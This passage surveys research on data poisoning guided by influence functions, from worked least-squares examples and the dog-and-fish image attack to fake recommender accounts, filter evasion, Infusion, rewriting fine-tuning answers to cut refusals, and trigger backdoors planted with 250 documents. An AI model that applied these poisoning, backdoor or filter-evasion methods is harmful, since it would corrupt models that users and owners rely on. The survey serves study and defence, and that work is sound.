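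Adding wrong labels to the training data also made predictions easier to reverse. When Yang, Xu and Yu raised the share of wrong labels from zero to 30%, the smallest set of examples that could reverse a prediction became clearly smaller on average, while the model's accuracy hardly fell. A model owner who watches only accuracy could therefore miss the change.

### An example with four points

A very small model shows how deletion and relabelling differ, and how adding up estimates can go wrong. Take four training examples with $x = 3, 2, 1, 1$ and labels $+1, +1, -1, -1$. Fit the line $y = wx$ by least squares, and predict the positive class when $wx$ is above zero. The best weight is

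$$w = \frac{\sum x_i y_i}{\sum x_i^2} = \frac{3+2-1-1}{9+4+1+1} = \frac{3}{15} = 0.2,$$

so a test point at $x = 1$ is positive.

Relabelling either of the first two points flips the prediction. Relabelling the point at $x=3$ changes the numerator from 3 to $-3$, which gives $w = -0.2$. Relabelling the point at $x=2$ gives $w = -1/15$, about $-0.07$.

Deleting either point alone does not flip the prediction. Without the point at $x=3$, the numerator is zero, so $w = 0$ and the result is a tie. Without the point at $x=2$, the weight is $1/11$, or about 0.09, and the prediction stays positive. Deleting both leaves only the two negative points, so $w$ drops to $-1$ and the prediction flips.

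The influence estimate does not detect this reversal. For least squares, the estimated effect of deleting a point is $-x_i(y_i - wx_i)/\sum x_j^2$. The first label lies 0.4 above the fitted line and the second lies 0.6 above it, so the estimates are $-3(0.4)/15$ and $-2(0.6)/15$, both $-0.08$. Adding them to 0.2 gives a predicted $w$ of 0.04, which is still positive. Deleting either of the remaining points would raise $w$, so the running total never crosses zero, and the method would report no set even though two deletions are enough.

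The estimate fails because, if either of the first two points is removed, the other still holds the line up and has more control over it than before. The estimates come from the full data, so they can't capture the effect of removing both. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, call this amplification and prove that any method that scores points once and picks the highest can fail because of it. The opposite can also happen, when two deletions that each move a prediction the right way partly cancel and together move it less than one of them would alone.

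Part of the error comes from leverage, a measure of how strongly a point controls the fit at its own position. Here it is $x_i^2/\sum x_j^2$, or 0.6 for the point at $x=3$. Dividing each estimate by one minus the leverage gives the exact effect of deleting that point alone. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) extends this correction to other models. In the example, the corrected sum predicts $w \approx -0.11$, which correctly predicts the flip but is still far from $-1$.

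A more thorough remedy is to delete one point, refit the model and recalculate all the scores before choosing the next. Once the point at $x=3$ is deleted, the estimated effect of deleting the point at $x=2$ grows from $-0.08$ to $-0.33$, and the method now predicts the flip. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods on linear regressions, and only this one-at-a-time procedure, using exact deletion effects, passed every test. But Hu and colleagues point out that if the most influential single point does not belong to the best set, the procedure goes wrong at the first step and can't correct the mistake later.

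A failed search is weak evidence that a prediction is safe, because retraining can confirm that a proposed set of examples reverses the prediction, but the deletion method cannot show that no such set exists. Deletion flipped 8% of essay grades with BERT features, so the share it could flip is at least 8% and may be higher.

Label changes are easier to analyse when the model is fitted by least squares, because the prediction is then a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the features. In the example the weights are 3/15, 2/15, 1/15 and 1/15. Switching several labels changes the prediction by exactly the sum of their separate effects, so sorting the labels by effect and adding the effects, largest first, until the decision reverses finds the true smallest set.

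Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, used this to calculate exactly how many predictions a given share of label changes could flip. They studied income records, mortgage applications and handwritten 1s and 7s. With 1% of labels open to change, 49.3% of the income predictions and 38.7% of the mortgage predictions could flip. With 2%, no choice of label changes could flip between 23% and 61% of predictions, depending on the dataset. The models and data differ from those in the relabelling paper, but these results are another reason to doubt the "always" claim.

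The results also depended on which labels could change and in which direction. With 12% of the income labels open to change, every prediction could flip. When Meyer and colleagues allowed changes only to the labels of White people, and only from high income to low, more than 60% of predictions were safe, although White people made up over 80% of the records. An attacker who can change only some records, or change them in only one direction, may be able to flip far fewer predictions than one who can make the same number of edits without those limits.

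### Beyond simple models

Both of Yang's papers are limited to models with a convex loss, meaning the loss surface is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. BERT supplied features for some of the classifiers, but the edits affected only the logistic regression on top. The results don't directly show how a neural network would change if it learned its features from the edited data.

*Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) found separate evidence that neural networks can be fragile in the same way, using the retraining-based method of that name to choose which CIFAR-10 training images to delete. For about half of the 300 test images sampled, deleting 250 or fewer of the 50,000 training images was enough to cause a misclassification, and for a fifth, deleting fewer than 40 was enough. Across many deleted sets, the predicted and actual effects of deletion had a correlation of 0.96.

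Another problem is that the smallest set may not be unique. In the four-point example, relabelling either the point at $x=3$ or the one at $x=2$ flips the prediction, so neither label can be called *the* reason for it. Yang, Jain and Wallace acknowledge that this would complicate an appeal. It also complicates protection, since an attacker can still change one of the two labels if the owner locks only the other.

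Yang, Jain and Wallace note that the set may also change with the random seed used in training. For a small neural network, Hu and colleagues had to average influence scores over five training runs. Even a set chosen from averaged scores may fail to reverse the decision in the one retraining run an attacker gets.

### A warning about just decisions

Yang, Xu and Yu warn that someone could use their method to overturn fair decisions by deliberately mislabelling genuine training data before the model is retrained. They suggest data checks, access controls and more robust models as protection. They don't report testing this attack, but their experiments come close to doing so. The hate-speech classifier that used word counts classified 87% of test posts correctly, and relabelling training examples flipped 87% of its predictions. If the two figures cover the same posts, relabelling reversed a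 correct classification for at least 74% of them.

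## Altering training images and adding fake ratings

Instead of deleting or relabelling training examples, an attacker could keep their labels and alter their content, or add new examples. Koh and Liang altered photographs so slightly that no one could see the difference, and believed theirs was the first attack of this kind to work on an accurate neural network. *Infusion*, by Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, later applied the same idea to training documents.

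### From weights to pixels

Suppose an attacker adds a small change $\delta$ to the pixels $x$ of a training image $z$. Write $g(x)$ for the gradient of the image's loss with respect to the parameters. Swapping the old image for the altered one then moves the parameters by about

$$-\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\,[\,g(x+\delta)-g(x)\,].$$

When $\delta$ is small, the difference between the two gradients is roughly $[\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)]\,\delta$. The matrix in brackets records how each pixel affects the example's pull on each parameter. Multiplying by the test gradient, as in the original influence formula, gives

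$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{pert}}(z,z_{\text{test}})^{\top} = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The result has one number per pixel. Dividing each number by $n$ gives the rate at which the test loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. An attacker who wants a wrong prediction therefore brightens the pixels with positive numbers and darkens those with negative ones.

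The formula is accurate only for small changes, so the attacker takes a short step, retrains the model and recalculates it. In the four-point model from the last section, the weight $w$ is 0.2, the points at $x=3$ and $x=2$ have positive labels, and the two at $x=1$ have negative ones. Suppose an attacker can move one of the negative points along the axis. The formula predicts that $w$ will fall by about 0.093 for each unit of movement, so moving the point to $x=3.14$ should bring $w$ to zero. Refitting the line after that move gives $w=0.04$, which is still positive. By taking further steps and recalculating for each one, the attacker can move the point past $x=4$, where $w$ becomes negative and the prediction flips.

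### Dogs and fish

Koh and Liang tested the attack on a classifier that told photos of dogs from photos of fish, using 900 training images of each. They took Inception v3, a pretrained image-recognition network, and froze every layer except the top one, so retraining only meant fitting a logistic regression to the network's features.

The classifier got 591 of 600 test images right. For each of those 591, Koh and Liang moved the pixels of a training image by a fixed step in the direction that raised the loss on that test image. They then trimmed the change so that every pixel still rounded to its original 8-bit value, retrained the top layer, and repeated this for 100 rounds.

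Altering one training image flipped 335 of the 591 predictions, or 57%. Altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one. Koh and Liang attacked each of these test images separately, with its own altered training set. When they instead targeted 30 photographs of Koh's dog at once, altering one training image flipped the predictions for 16 of them.

Each altered image differed from the original in pixels by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class. The difference was much larger in the network's features, where it was about as large as the average distance measured in those features. Koh and Liang noted that an owner might therefore detect the attack by examining the features.

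The 8-bit rule guarantees that nobody can see the change, but it also prevents an ordinary 8-bit image file from storing it. An attacker would need write access to pixel values stored at higher precision, which someone who only uploads photographs doesn't have.

### Why ambiguous images were the best targets

One of the most effective images to alter showed both a dog and a fish. The classifier gave its label a probability of 77%, the lowest for any training image, and the next lowest was 90%. Mislabelled images also make good targets, for the same reason. In a logistic regression with features $v$, label $y=\pm1$ and weights $\theta$, let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. Then

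$$\nabla_v\nabla_\theta L = -q\left[\,y I - (1-q)\,v\theta^{\top}\right],$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The factor $q$ multiplies everything, just as it does in the influence of a whole example. For the image with the dog and the fish, $q$ was 0.23, so a given change in its features would have about 23 times the effect of the same change to an image whose label the model was 99% sure of, other things equal. An owner who removes ambiguous images and corrects wrong labels also takes away some of an attacker's best material.

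The frozen network made the attack easier in another way, because the top layer had 2,048 features and only 1,800 examples to learn from. The data therefore constrained the model only weakly in many directions. Koh and Liang observed that the attack pushed the model in such directions, and they expected it to get harder as the training set grew. Freezing also kept the relationship between pixels and features fixed between rounds. Training the whole network on the altered images could have changed that relationship, and the experiment didn't test whether the attack would still have worked.

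With only two classes, moving a prediction far enough from the right answer always produces the other one. Producing one particular wrong answer out of a thousand is harder. Koh and Liang's attacker also had the model, all the training data and the exact test image, and could retrain the model as many times as the method needed.

Koh and Liang acknowledge that their attack is mathematically equivalent to one that Biggio and colleagues published in 2012 against a simpler classifier, although the earlier attack visibly distorted its training images. The dog-and-fish result is best read as the first demonstration that invisible changes to training images could be enough to change a prediction under favourable conditions.

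### Fake accounts in recommender systems

Few attackers can alter a photograph in someone else's training set, but anyone with an account on a shopping or review site can add to its recommender system's training data by submitting ratings. The site can't simply stop accepting ratings, because it can't take away its users' right to submit them, as Wu, Lian and colleagues (2023) point out in *Influence-Driven Data Poisoning for Robust Recommender Systems*. Sellers also have a reason to submit fake ratings, since they want their products recommended to more people.

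An account holder can't usually edit other people's ratings, so knowing which real users matter helps only in designing fake users. Fang, Gong and Liu (2020) designed an attack on this basis in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*. The attack targets matrix factorisation, a common type of recommender system that learns a list of numbers $x_u$ for each user and a list $y_i$ for each item, then predicts the user's rating of the item as $x_u^{\top}y_i$. The system recommends the ten unrated items with the highest predictions.

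Each fake account gives the target item the top rating and rates up to 20 other items, called fillers. The fillers determine which real users the account resembles. The top rating pulls the target's numbers towards those of the fake account, which raises the target's predicted rating for real users with similar tastes.

To choose the fillers, Fang and colleagues use an influence function to estimate how much removing each real user would change the predicted ratings of the target item. They keep the 400 users with the largest effects and look for fillers that would push the target into those users' top ten. The scores this calculation produces might look odd, so the fake accounts instead give each filler a score drawn from around its real average.

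Fang and colleagues tested the attack on two datasets, one of them from the review site Yelp, with 11,534 users and about 505,000 ratings. The table shows the percentage of real Yelp users who had the target in their top ten recommendations, averaged over ten randomly chosen targets. The first attack is older and picks fillers at random. The next two are versions of the new attack, one aimed at all real users and one at the 400 influential ones. The last column shows the results of the influential-user attack after a detector has removed suspected fake accounts.

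| Fake accounts, as a share of real users | Random fillers | Aimed at all users | Aimed at influential users | Influential users, after detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.3% (about 35) | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.5% (about 58) | 16.2 | 23.0 | 22.6 | 4.7 |
| 1% (about 115) | 41.6 | 43.2 | 44.2 | 18.3 |
| 3% (about 346) | 49.2 | 53.2 | 54.3 | 39.7 |
| 5% (about 577) | 64.4 | 68.1 | 68.1 | 45.0 |

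Adding 58 fake accounts raised the number of people with the target in their top ten from about 17 to about 2,600, roughly a 150-fold increase. On the other dataset, Amazon digital music ratings, the same proportion of fake accounts raised the share of people with the target in their top ten from 0.17% to 15.2%.

Targeting influential users instead of everyone helped little. It never added more than two percentage points in either dataset, and it did slightly worse with 58 accounts on Yelp. Targeting 400 random users was clearly worse than targeting influential ones, so influence is a good way to choose a subset if an attacker is going to use one. Careful design of the fillers helped most when accounts were scarce. With 35 accounts on Yelp, the new attack reached nearly three times as many people as random fillers did, but with 577 the gap was small.

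The detector had an unusual advantage because Fang and colleagues trained it on 800 real accounts and 800 fake ones from the same attack it had to catch. It cut the effect of 58 fake accounts by about four-fifths, but 577 still got the target recommended to 45% of users. A site without examples of the attack to train on would probably do worse.

All these figures are for an attacker who knows every rating and all the system's settings. Fang and colleagues also tested an attacker who saw only some of the ratings, starting with those closest to the target item, and didn't know how many numbers the system used to represent each user. The attack still beat an earlier method, and it improved as the attacker saw more ratings. *LOKI* describes an attack that needs even less access. The attacker practises on a simulated recommender, uses influence functions to estimate the effect of each fake record,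 and relies on the results carrying over to the real recommender. *Single-User Injection for Invisible Shilling Attack against Recommender Systems* (2023) uses influence functions to design a single fake user.

### Adding helpful fake users as a defence

Wu and colleagues propose Infmix, an attack on recommender systems that uses separate steps to make fake users realistic and to make them harmful. A generator first produces realistic candidate profiles, using only a few known users. An influence function then estimates how much harm each candidate would do, without retraining the system, and the attacker submits the most harmful ones. They tested Infmix against six recommender systems on four datasets and report that it outperformed other attacks.

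Wu and colleagues use the same tool, an influence function, for defence. The system's owner adds fake users, chosen with the influence function to reduce the system's error on its training data. Wu and colleagues call this fighting fire with fire, and they report a theoretical argument for it and experiments in which it made recommendations more robust. A plausible reason is that the extra users constrain the model in directions where real data are sparse, so an attacker has more data to outweigh. However, the owner can measure error only on the data it has, which may already include an attacker's ratings.

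Xu, Wu and Lian (2023) argue in *Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense* that most robust training methods suit only one model or one type of attack. They propose briefly retraining the model on similar training data just before it makes each recommendation.

### Why outlier filters did not stop the attacks

A simpler defence is to remove unusual examples before training. An attacker's examples have to differ from ordinary ones to change the model much, so a filter for outliers should catch them. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested this defence against an attacker who adds examples amounting to at most 3% of the training set. This attacker wants the classifier to make more mistakes in general, not to flip one chosen prediction.

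They used five filters, each of which discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class:

- One measured an example's distance from the average of its class.
- Another measured that distance only along the line between the two class averages.
- A third trained a model on all the data and removed the examples that it fitted worst.
- The fourth looked for examples that didn't fit the main patterns of variation in the data.
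- The last removed examples that were far from their nearest neighbours.

Clustering the added examples defeats the last three. An added example with several near-copies has close neighbours, even if the group is far from everything else. A tight group can also become one of the main patterns of variation in the data. And when the filter's own model trains on the whole dataset, training pushes it strongly to fit the group, because fitting one member fits them all.

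Clustering the added examples also barely weakens the attack. Koh and colleagues studied two-class logistic regression and a related classifier, the support vector machine. They proved that if a fixed filter allows a convex region for each class (one with no dents or holes), an attacker who can produce a model with a varied set of added examples can also produce it by repeating just two, one in each class, as often as necessary. An owner could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker could make the copies differ by adding a little random noise.

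The filters based on class averages are harder to manipulate because 3% of the data can't move an average far, so the attacker works within their limits. The influence attack starts with real examples that have the wrong label and changes them using the same formula as the altered dog photographs, but it raises the average test loss instead of the loss on one image. After each step, it moves any example outside the filters' limits to the nearest permitted point.

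A spam classifier trained on 4,137 emails from the Enron dataset had an error rate of 3% before the attack. Adding 1% of poisoned data, about 41 emails, raised it to 13%, and adding 3% raised it to 21%, whichever filter the owner used. An earlier version of the attack, without the clustering and some other improvements, never raised the error rate above 10%.

Koh and colleagues also ran the filters on the network's features for the dog and fish photographs, and 54 added examples still raised the error from about 1% to 8%. This was only a partial test of whether checking features would catch an attacker, because the attacker could choose any feature values without having to find photographs that produced them. On handwritten 1s and 7s, the attack had no appreciable effect, which agrees with an earlier proof that the two filters based on class averages protect that dataset well. So filtering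 can work, but the owner can't count on it for every dataset.

Influence functions were again less effective than another method. The paper's best-known results, an error of 24% on the spam data and 29% on movie reviews, come from an attack that first picks a bad model the training data could plausibly produce, then uses it to choose examples that will lead the owner's training towards that model. The influence attack was too slow to run on the movie reviews. On the spam data it took 286 minutes to reach an error of 17%, while a third attack, also built around a chosen bad model, took 27 seconds. Unlike the method behind the best-known results, the influence attack can also target a single prediction.

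The influence attack was also the most sensitive to wrong guesses about the owner's training. When the owner penalised large weights a tenth as strongly as the attacker expected, the error rate it caused fell below 10% against the filter based on distance from the class average. Against the filter that removes badly fitted examples, all three attacks became much weaker when the owner used a different loss function or trained less thoroughly than the attacker had assumed. Keeping those details private therefore gives an owner some protection.

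A person reading the data might also notice what the filters missed. The spam classifier's input is a list of word counts for each email, and the attacker's lists don't have to match any grammatical sentence. But Koh and colleagues were concerned with datasets too large for anyone to read.

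## Do influence-guided edits work on language models?

Influence-guided edits to training data have so far shifted language models' probabilities much more often than they have changed the models' output. In the clearest exception, researchers replaced the answers in influential fine-tuning examples, but anyone reading the data could have spotted those changes.

The most direct test is Infusion, a method that Rosser and colleagues published in February 2026. The attacker has a surrogate model, including its parameters, and a representative sample of the training data. They can edit 100 to 200 documents in the real training set, but can't control the order of the documents or any later training. Most attacks that poison language models plant explicit examples of the behaviour the attacker wants, but Infusion's edits don't have to contain that behaviour.

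### Infusion on photographs

The attacker first expresses the goal as a number, such as the probability that the model labels a particular photograph of a car as a ship. An influence function then scores every training example by its effect on that number, and the attacker selects the 100 with the most negative scores. Rosser and colleagues describe these as the examples whose removal would help the attacker most, although their printed formula gives negative scores to examples that already help. The attacker then changes each of the 100 in small steps, using Koh and Liang's formula for altering pixels and keeping the total change within a set limit. Finally, the attacker retrains the model briefly from a copy saved near the end of training and measures the number again.

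Unlike Koh and Liang's attack, Infusion works on the whole network, and it approximates the Hessian with a method called EK-FAC, which *From Reweighting to Rewriting* also uses and sets out in detail. It treats each layer separately. For a layer with inputs $a$ and output gradients $g$, it starts from

$$H_{\text{layer}} \approx \mathbb{E}[aa^{\top}]\otimes\mathbb{E}[gg^{\top}],$$

where $\otimes$ combines two small matrices into a large one. The inverse of the large matrix is the same combination of the two small inverses, so there is no need to build the large one. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights, and its block of the Hessian has about 69 billion entries, but each small matrix has only 262,144. EK-FAC then uses the training gradients to correct the curvature in each direction.

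Rosser and colleagues trained a small image classifier on 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs for ten epochs, or passes through the data. They then tried to push the model's prediction for each of 200 test photographs toward each of the ten classes, for 2,000 trials in total. In each trial they altered 100 training photographs, 0.2% of the total, and repeated the last epoch. The target class's probability rose in every trial, by 23.2 percentage points on average, and the share of trials in which the model ranked that class first rose from 10% to 37%.

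The 10% comes from the experiment's design, because one of the ten targets was always the class that the model already predicted. In the other 1,800 trials, the prediction flipped 547 times, or about 30%. Koh and Liang's attack succeeded more often, but with only two classes and a frozen network. Infusion had to produce one particular wrong class in a network that could relearn its features, so its 30% is arguably more impressive.

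Altering photographs chosen by influence score had a much stronger effect than altering 100 random examples or the last 100 in the training order. The direction of the changes also mattered, since random noise of the same size did almost nothing.

A cruder attack, however, raised the target label's probability more than Infusion did. Rosser and colleagues replaced the 100 influential examples with copies of the test photograph, each carrying the target label. Infusion came close to this result only in some trials, though it clearly beat replacing a single example with such a copy. The copies would be obvious to anyone who looked through the data, whereas the researchers describe Infusion's changes as imperceptible.

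The effect also generally shrank as Rosser and colleagues retrained for longer, moving the starting point back from the last epoch towards a full run from scratch. An owner who trains a new model on the edited data does the full run, so the 37% was measured under easier conditions than an attacker would usually face.

Edits designed for one kind of network carried over only weakly to another. In 300 trials, Rosser and colleagues designed edits on a residual network and on a simpler convolutional one, then retrained both networks on each set. Edits from the simpler network transferred better than those from the residual one, and some pairs of classes transferred far better than others. The researchers often saw shifts of 20 to 50 points, compared with at most 10 for random noise. But they charted the best result for each pair of classes, so the typical shift was presumably smaller.

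### Ciphers and children's stories

To find out when the method works, Rosser and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on 30,000 Caesar ciphers. A Caesar cipher shifts every letter of a message by a fixed number of places. The attack altered 100 training examples, or 0.3% of them (the paper mistakenly gives 0.03%), to make the model apply one shift when the prompt asked for another. The edits changed the lists of numbers that represent letters inside the model, not the letters themselves. Someone who can only edit text couldn't do this, and Rosser and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic.

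The attack worked poorly when the model was confident. In one trial with a 29-letter alphabet, the prompt specified a shift of 16, and the attack was meant to make the model use 9 instead. The probability of 9 relative to 16 rose roughly ninefold, more than for any other alternative, but the model still gave 16 a much higher probability.

Across 1,517 trials, the attack tended to gain most where the model already gave the target shift some probability. Rosser and colleagues conclude that Infusion mainly amplifies tendencies a model already has. The correlation between initial probability and gain was 0.65 for the 29-letter alphabet and 0.36 for the ordinary one, which leaves most of the variation unexplained.

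Arithmetic may explain some of the rest, because transformers trained on this kind of task often represent the letters as points around a circle. With a 26-letter alphabet, shifts that share a factor with 26 were easier to attack. The attack did uniformly worse with 29 letters; 29 is prime, so no shift shares a factor with it. Rosser and colleagues suggest that Infusion might bring out hidden and possibly harmful behaviour in large language models in the same way, but experiments on a cipher model can't show whether it would.

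Rosser and colleagues' last experiment used ordinary text. The model had 8 million parameters and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of 2.12 million simple children's stories. The researchers tried to make it predict one animal where it would normally predict another, such as "cat" in place of "bee". To do this, they altered 100 of the last 64,000 stories in the training run and then repeated the final 1,000 training steps.

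A word can't change by a tiny amount as a pixel can, so Infusion treats each position in a story as a blend of all 50,257 tokens in the model's vocabulary. It shifts the blend gradually, then picks the token with the largest share. This changed about 19 tokens per story, or a tenth of the text, and the result was often easy to spot. For example, "Once upon a time there was a bird cage" became "Once upon a stern there one a st falls Ky". Later in the same story, some mentions of cats became mentions of bees. It isn't obvious why that would help, since the aim was to make the model predict "cat" instead of "bee".

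The edits moved the probabilities in the intended direction for most of the 90 pairs of animals, and the target animal gained more than untargeted animals did. But the target became more likely than the original animal at only about 0.1% of the positions tested.

Rosser and colleagues put this down to less accurate influence estimates, the difficulty of editing words, the larger model and the smaller share of the data they altered. They write that there is no good evidence that current attacks would survive full pretraining (the main stage of a language model's training) or the later training that turns the model into an assistant.

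Infusion argues that attackers have an advantage because they need only one combination that works, while defenders have to guard against all of them. That is true, but the attacker has to know which combination works. Searching on a surrogate model helps only if success there predicts success on the real model, and Infusion's transfer results are weak.

### Why influence estimates weaken in large networks

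Influence functions rest on assumptions that deep networks break. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) measures how much each broken assumption contributes to the gap between an influence estimate and the result of actual retraining.

Part of the gap arises because retraining starts from scratch. A neural network, unlike a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, has many good solutions, so retraining can end up far from the original model, while the influence formula describes only models close to it. The constant that researchers add to the Hessian's diagonal widens the gap because it penalizes moving away from the original parameters.

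Stopping training before it reaches a minimum matters too, because if someone then removes an example and trains further, much of the change comes from the extra training rather than from the missing example. There are also two approximation errors, one from treating a curved response as a straight line and the other from computing the inverse Hessian only roughly.

In every neural network that Bae and colleagues tested, these two errors were small compared with the effects of the starting point, the added constant and early stopping. The estimates turned out to be good answers to a different question. Suppose the model has to get worse at the removed example while its other predictions and its parameters stay close to what they were. Its new parameters are the ones that minimise

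$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i D\big(f(\theta,x_i),f(\hat\theta,x_i)\big)-\frac{1}{n}L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2.$$

Here $f$ is the network's output and $D$ measures how far that output has moved from the original model's. The middle term raises the loss on the removed example $z$, and the last term keeps the parameters close to the original ones.

The table shows the correlation between the estimated change in test loss and three versions of the actual change, for networks trained on handwritten digits. The last column gives the correlation for the version in the formula.

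| Network | Retraining from scratch | Training on from the original parameters | Staying close to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Bae and colleagues deleted only 20 random examples per network, so individual figures are rough, but the estimates clearly failed to predict the results of either kind of retraining. Even the runs from scratch used the same random starting parameters as the original run, which an attacker couldn't arrange. In a small transformer language model, early stopping was the largest cause of the gap between the estimates and the retraining results.

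Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions are therefore less fragile than critics had claimed, and they list data poisoning among the uses for which answering the easier question is good enough. That may well be true for finding mislabelled examples, but a poisoning attack has to work on the model that the owner actually trains. Infusion did best in a short run from existing parameters, much like the conditions the estimates describe, and its effect faded as retraining moved away from those conditions.

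As Bae and colleagues removed more of the data, the error from the linear approximation rose sharply and the starting point mattered more. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that adding up estimates for single examples tends to understate a group's true effect but usually still ranks groups in roughly the right order. An attacker who only wants to know which examples to edit can use estimates that are too small, as long as the ranking is right.

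### Rewriting the answers in fine-tuning data

A good ranking of training examples by influence may be of little use to someone who can only delete examples. Recent studies of large language models found that deleting influential examples often worked little better than deleting random ones. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* tests whether the problem is which examples were chosen or how they were edited.

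The researchers fine-tuned four open models of one to seven billion parameters, training each one further on the same 64,000 examples of instructions paired with good responses. They wanted to change a behaviour called abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise.

They used 300 such questions to rank the training examples by influence, then took 1,600 (2.5% of the data) from each end of the ranking. One example that supposedly encouraged abstention asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the training response declined to give it. One that supposedly discouraged it asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know?", and the training response answered anyway.

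Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and worked no better than doing the same to random examples. Changing the weights or the number of examples didn't fix this. Replacing the responses worked much better. The models abstained more when the new responses were refusals and less when the new responses agreed to answer. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions that each model declined after the researchers replaced 1,600 training responses with refusals.

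| Model | No edits | Random examples | Examples that encouraged abstention | Examples that discouraged abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35 | 39 | 43 | 49 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48 | 48 | 56 | 63 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42 | 47 | 63 | 49 |
| OLMo2-7B | 47 | 50 | 60 | 63 |

Rewriting random examples increased refusals by at most 5.5 percentage points, while rewriting influential ones increased them by 7 to 21. On the smallest model, choosing examples with influence functions had a larger lasting effect than the other selection methods tested, including TRAK, a faster attribution method. Some of the extra refusals were to answerable questions.

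Rewriting has an advantage over deletion here, much as relabelling does in logistic regression. Training on a new response to which the model assigns low probability has a large effect on the model, and the editor can choose the direction of that effect. When the researchers recalculated influence using the rewritten refusals, the examples that had been scored as discouraging abstention had scores of the opposite sign.

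The same kind of edit can weaken a model's safeguards. The researchers ranked OLMo2-7B's training examples by their influence on refusing harmful requests, then replaced the responses in the 1,600 that most encouraged refusal with statements of compliance. The model's safety score on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 84% to 42%. Rewriting 1,600 random examples lowered it to 63%. Deleting examples had little effect, with a score of 83% after deleting influential ones and 81% after deleting random ones.

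On other tests, choosing examples by influence made less difference. Rewriting influential examples lowered scores on the harmful requests in WildJailbreak from 79% to 33%, and rewriting random ones lowered them to 35%. On a collection of prompts that people have used to get round safeguards, random rewriting did slightly more damage. A good deal of the harm therefore came from putting 1,600 bad answers into the data, regardless of which examples were rewritten.

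A small model could identify which training examples to rewrite for larger ones. The two OLMo models shared 41.5% of the examples at one end of their rankings and 49.5% at the other, where chance would give 2.5%. When the researchers used OLMo2-1B's ranking to choose examples for the other three models, rewriting them generally had a much larger effect than rewriting random examples, and sometimes a larger effect than rewriting examples chosen with the target model's own ranking. This is better evidence that surrogates work than Infusion's transfer results, but the surrogate here had exactly the same training data as its targets, and an outsider with only similar data might do worse.

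The researchers weren't trying to hide their edits. They drew the statements of compliance from a list of 20, so each one appeared about 80 times in the data, and an owner could easily have found them by searching for repeated responses.

### Following a change through the whole of training

Influence functions work from a finished model, whereas a metagradient follows the effect of a small change through every step of training. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, worked out how to calculate metagradients exactly for models with billions of parameters. Suppose training step $t$ turns the state $s_t$ into $s_{t+1}=h_t(s_t,w)$, where $w$ describes the training data. The effect of the data on a final measurement $f$ is then

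$$\frac{df}{dw}=\sum_t \frac{\partial f}{\partial s_{t+1}}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial w}.$$

The calculation runs backwards through training, which normally requires storing the model's state at every step. Engstrom and colleagues store a few states and recreate the others by repeating parts of the run. For a run of 1,000 steps, they could keep about 30 states in memory and do as much computation as four training runs.

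An attack that used metagradients to corrupt 2.5% of the CIFAR-10 training data cut a classifier's accuracy from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack had reduced it only to 91%. The metagradient attack lowers overall accuracy rather than changing a chosen prediction, but it suggests that some of Infusion's weakness comes from its approximations. With a better gradient, corrupting a small share of the data can greatly reduce the accuracy of a network that learns all its features from that data.

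The method needs more control over training than most attackers have, because it assumes that every run repeats exactly, with the same data order and random choices. Ordinary training routines also often produce infinite or useless metagradients, so Engstrom and colleagues modified the routines to respond more smoothly to changes. In their work on language models, they used metagradients to select fine-tuning data for Gemma-2B, a small open model, rather than to poison training data. The selected data gave better results than the full set. Better gradients wouldn't solve Infusion's problem with text, because an edit still has to replace a whole word rather than adjust it slightly.

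### Poisoning that needs no attribution

An attacker willing to plant explicit examples does not need influence scores. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish, to teach the models to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

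Poisoning worked with 250 documents in models of every size tested, but not with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this didn't protect them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

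Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

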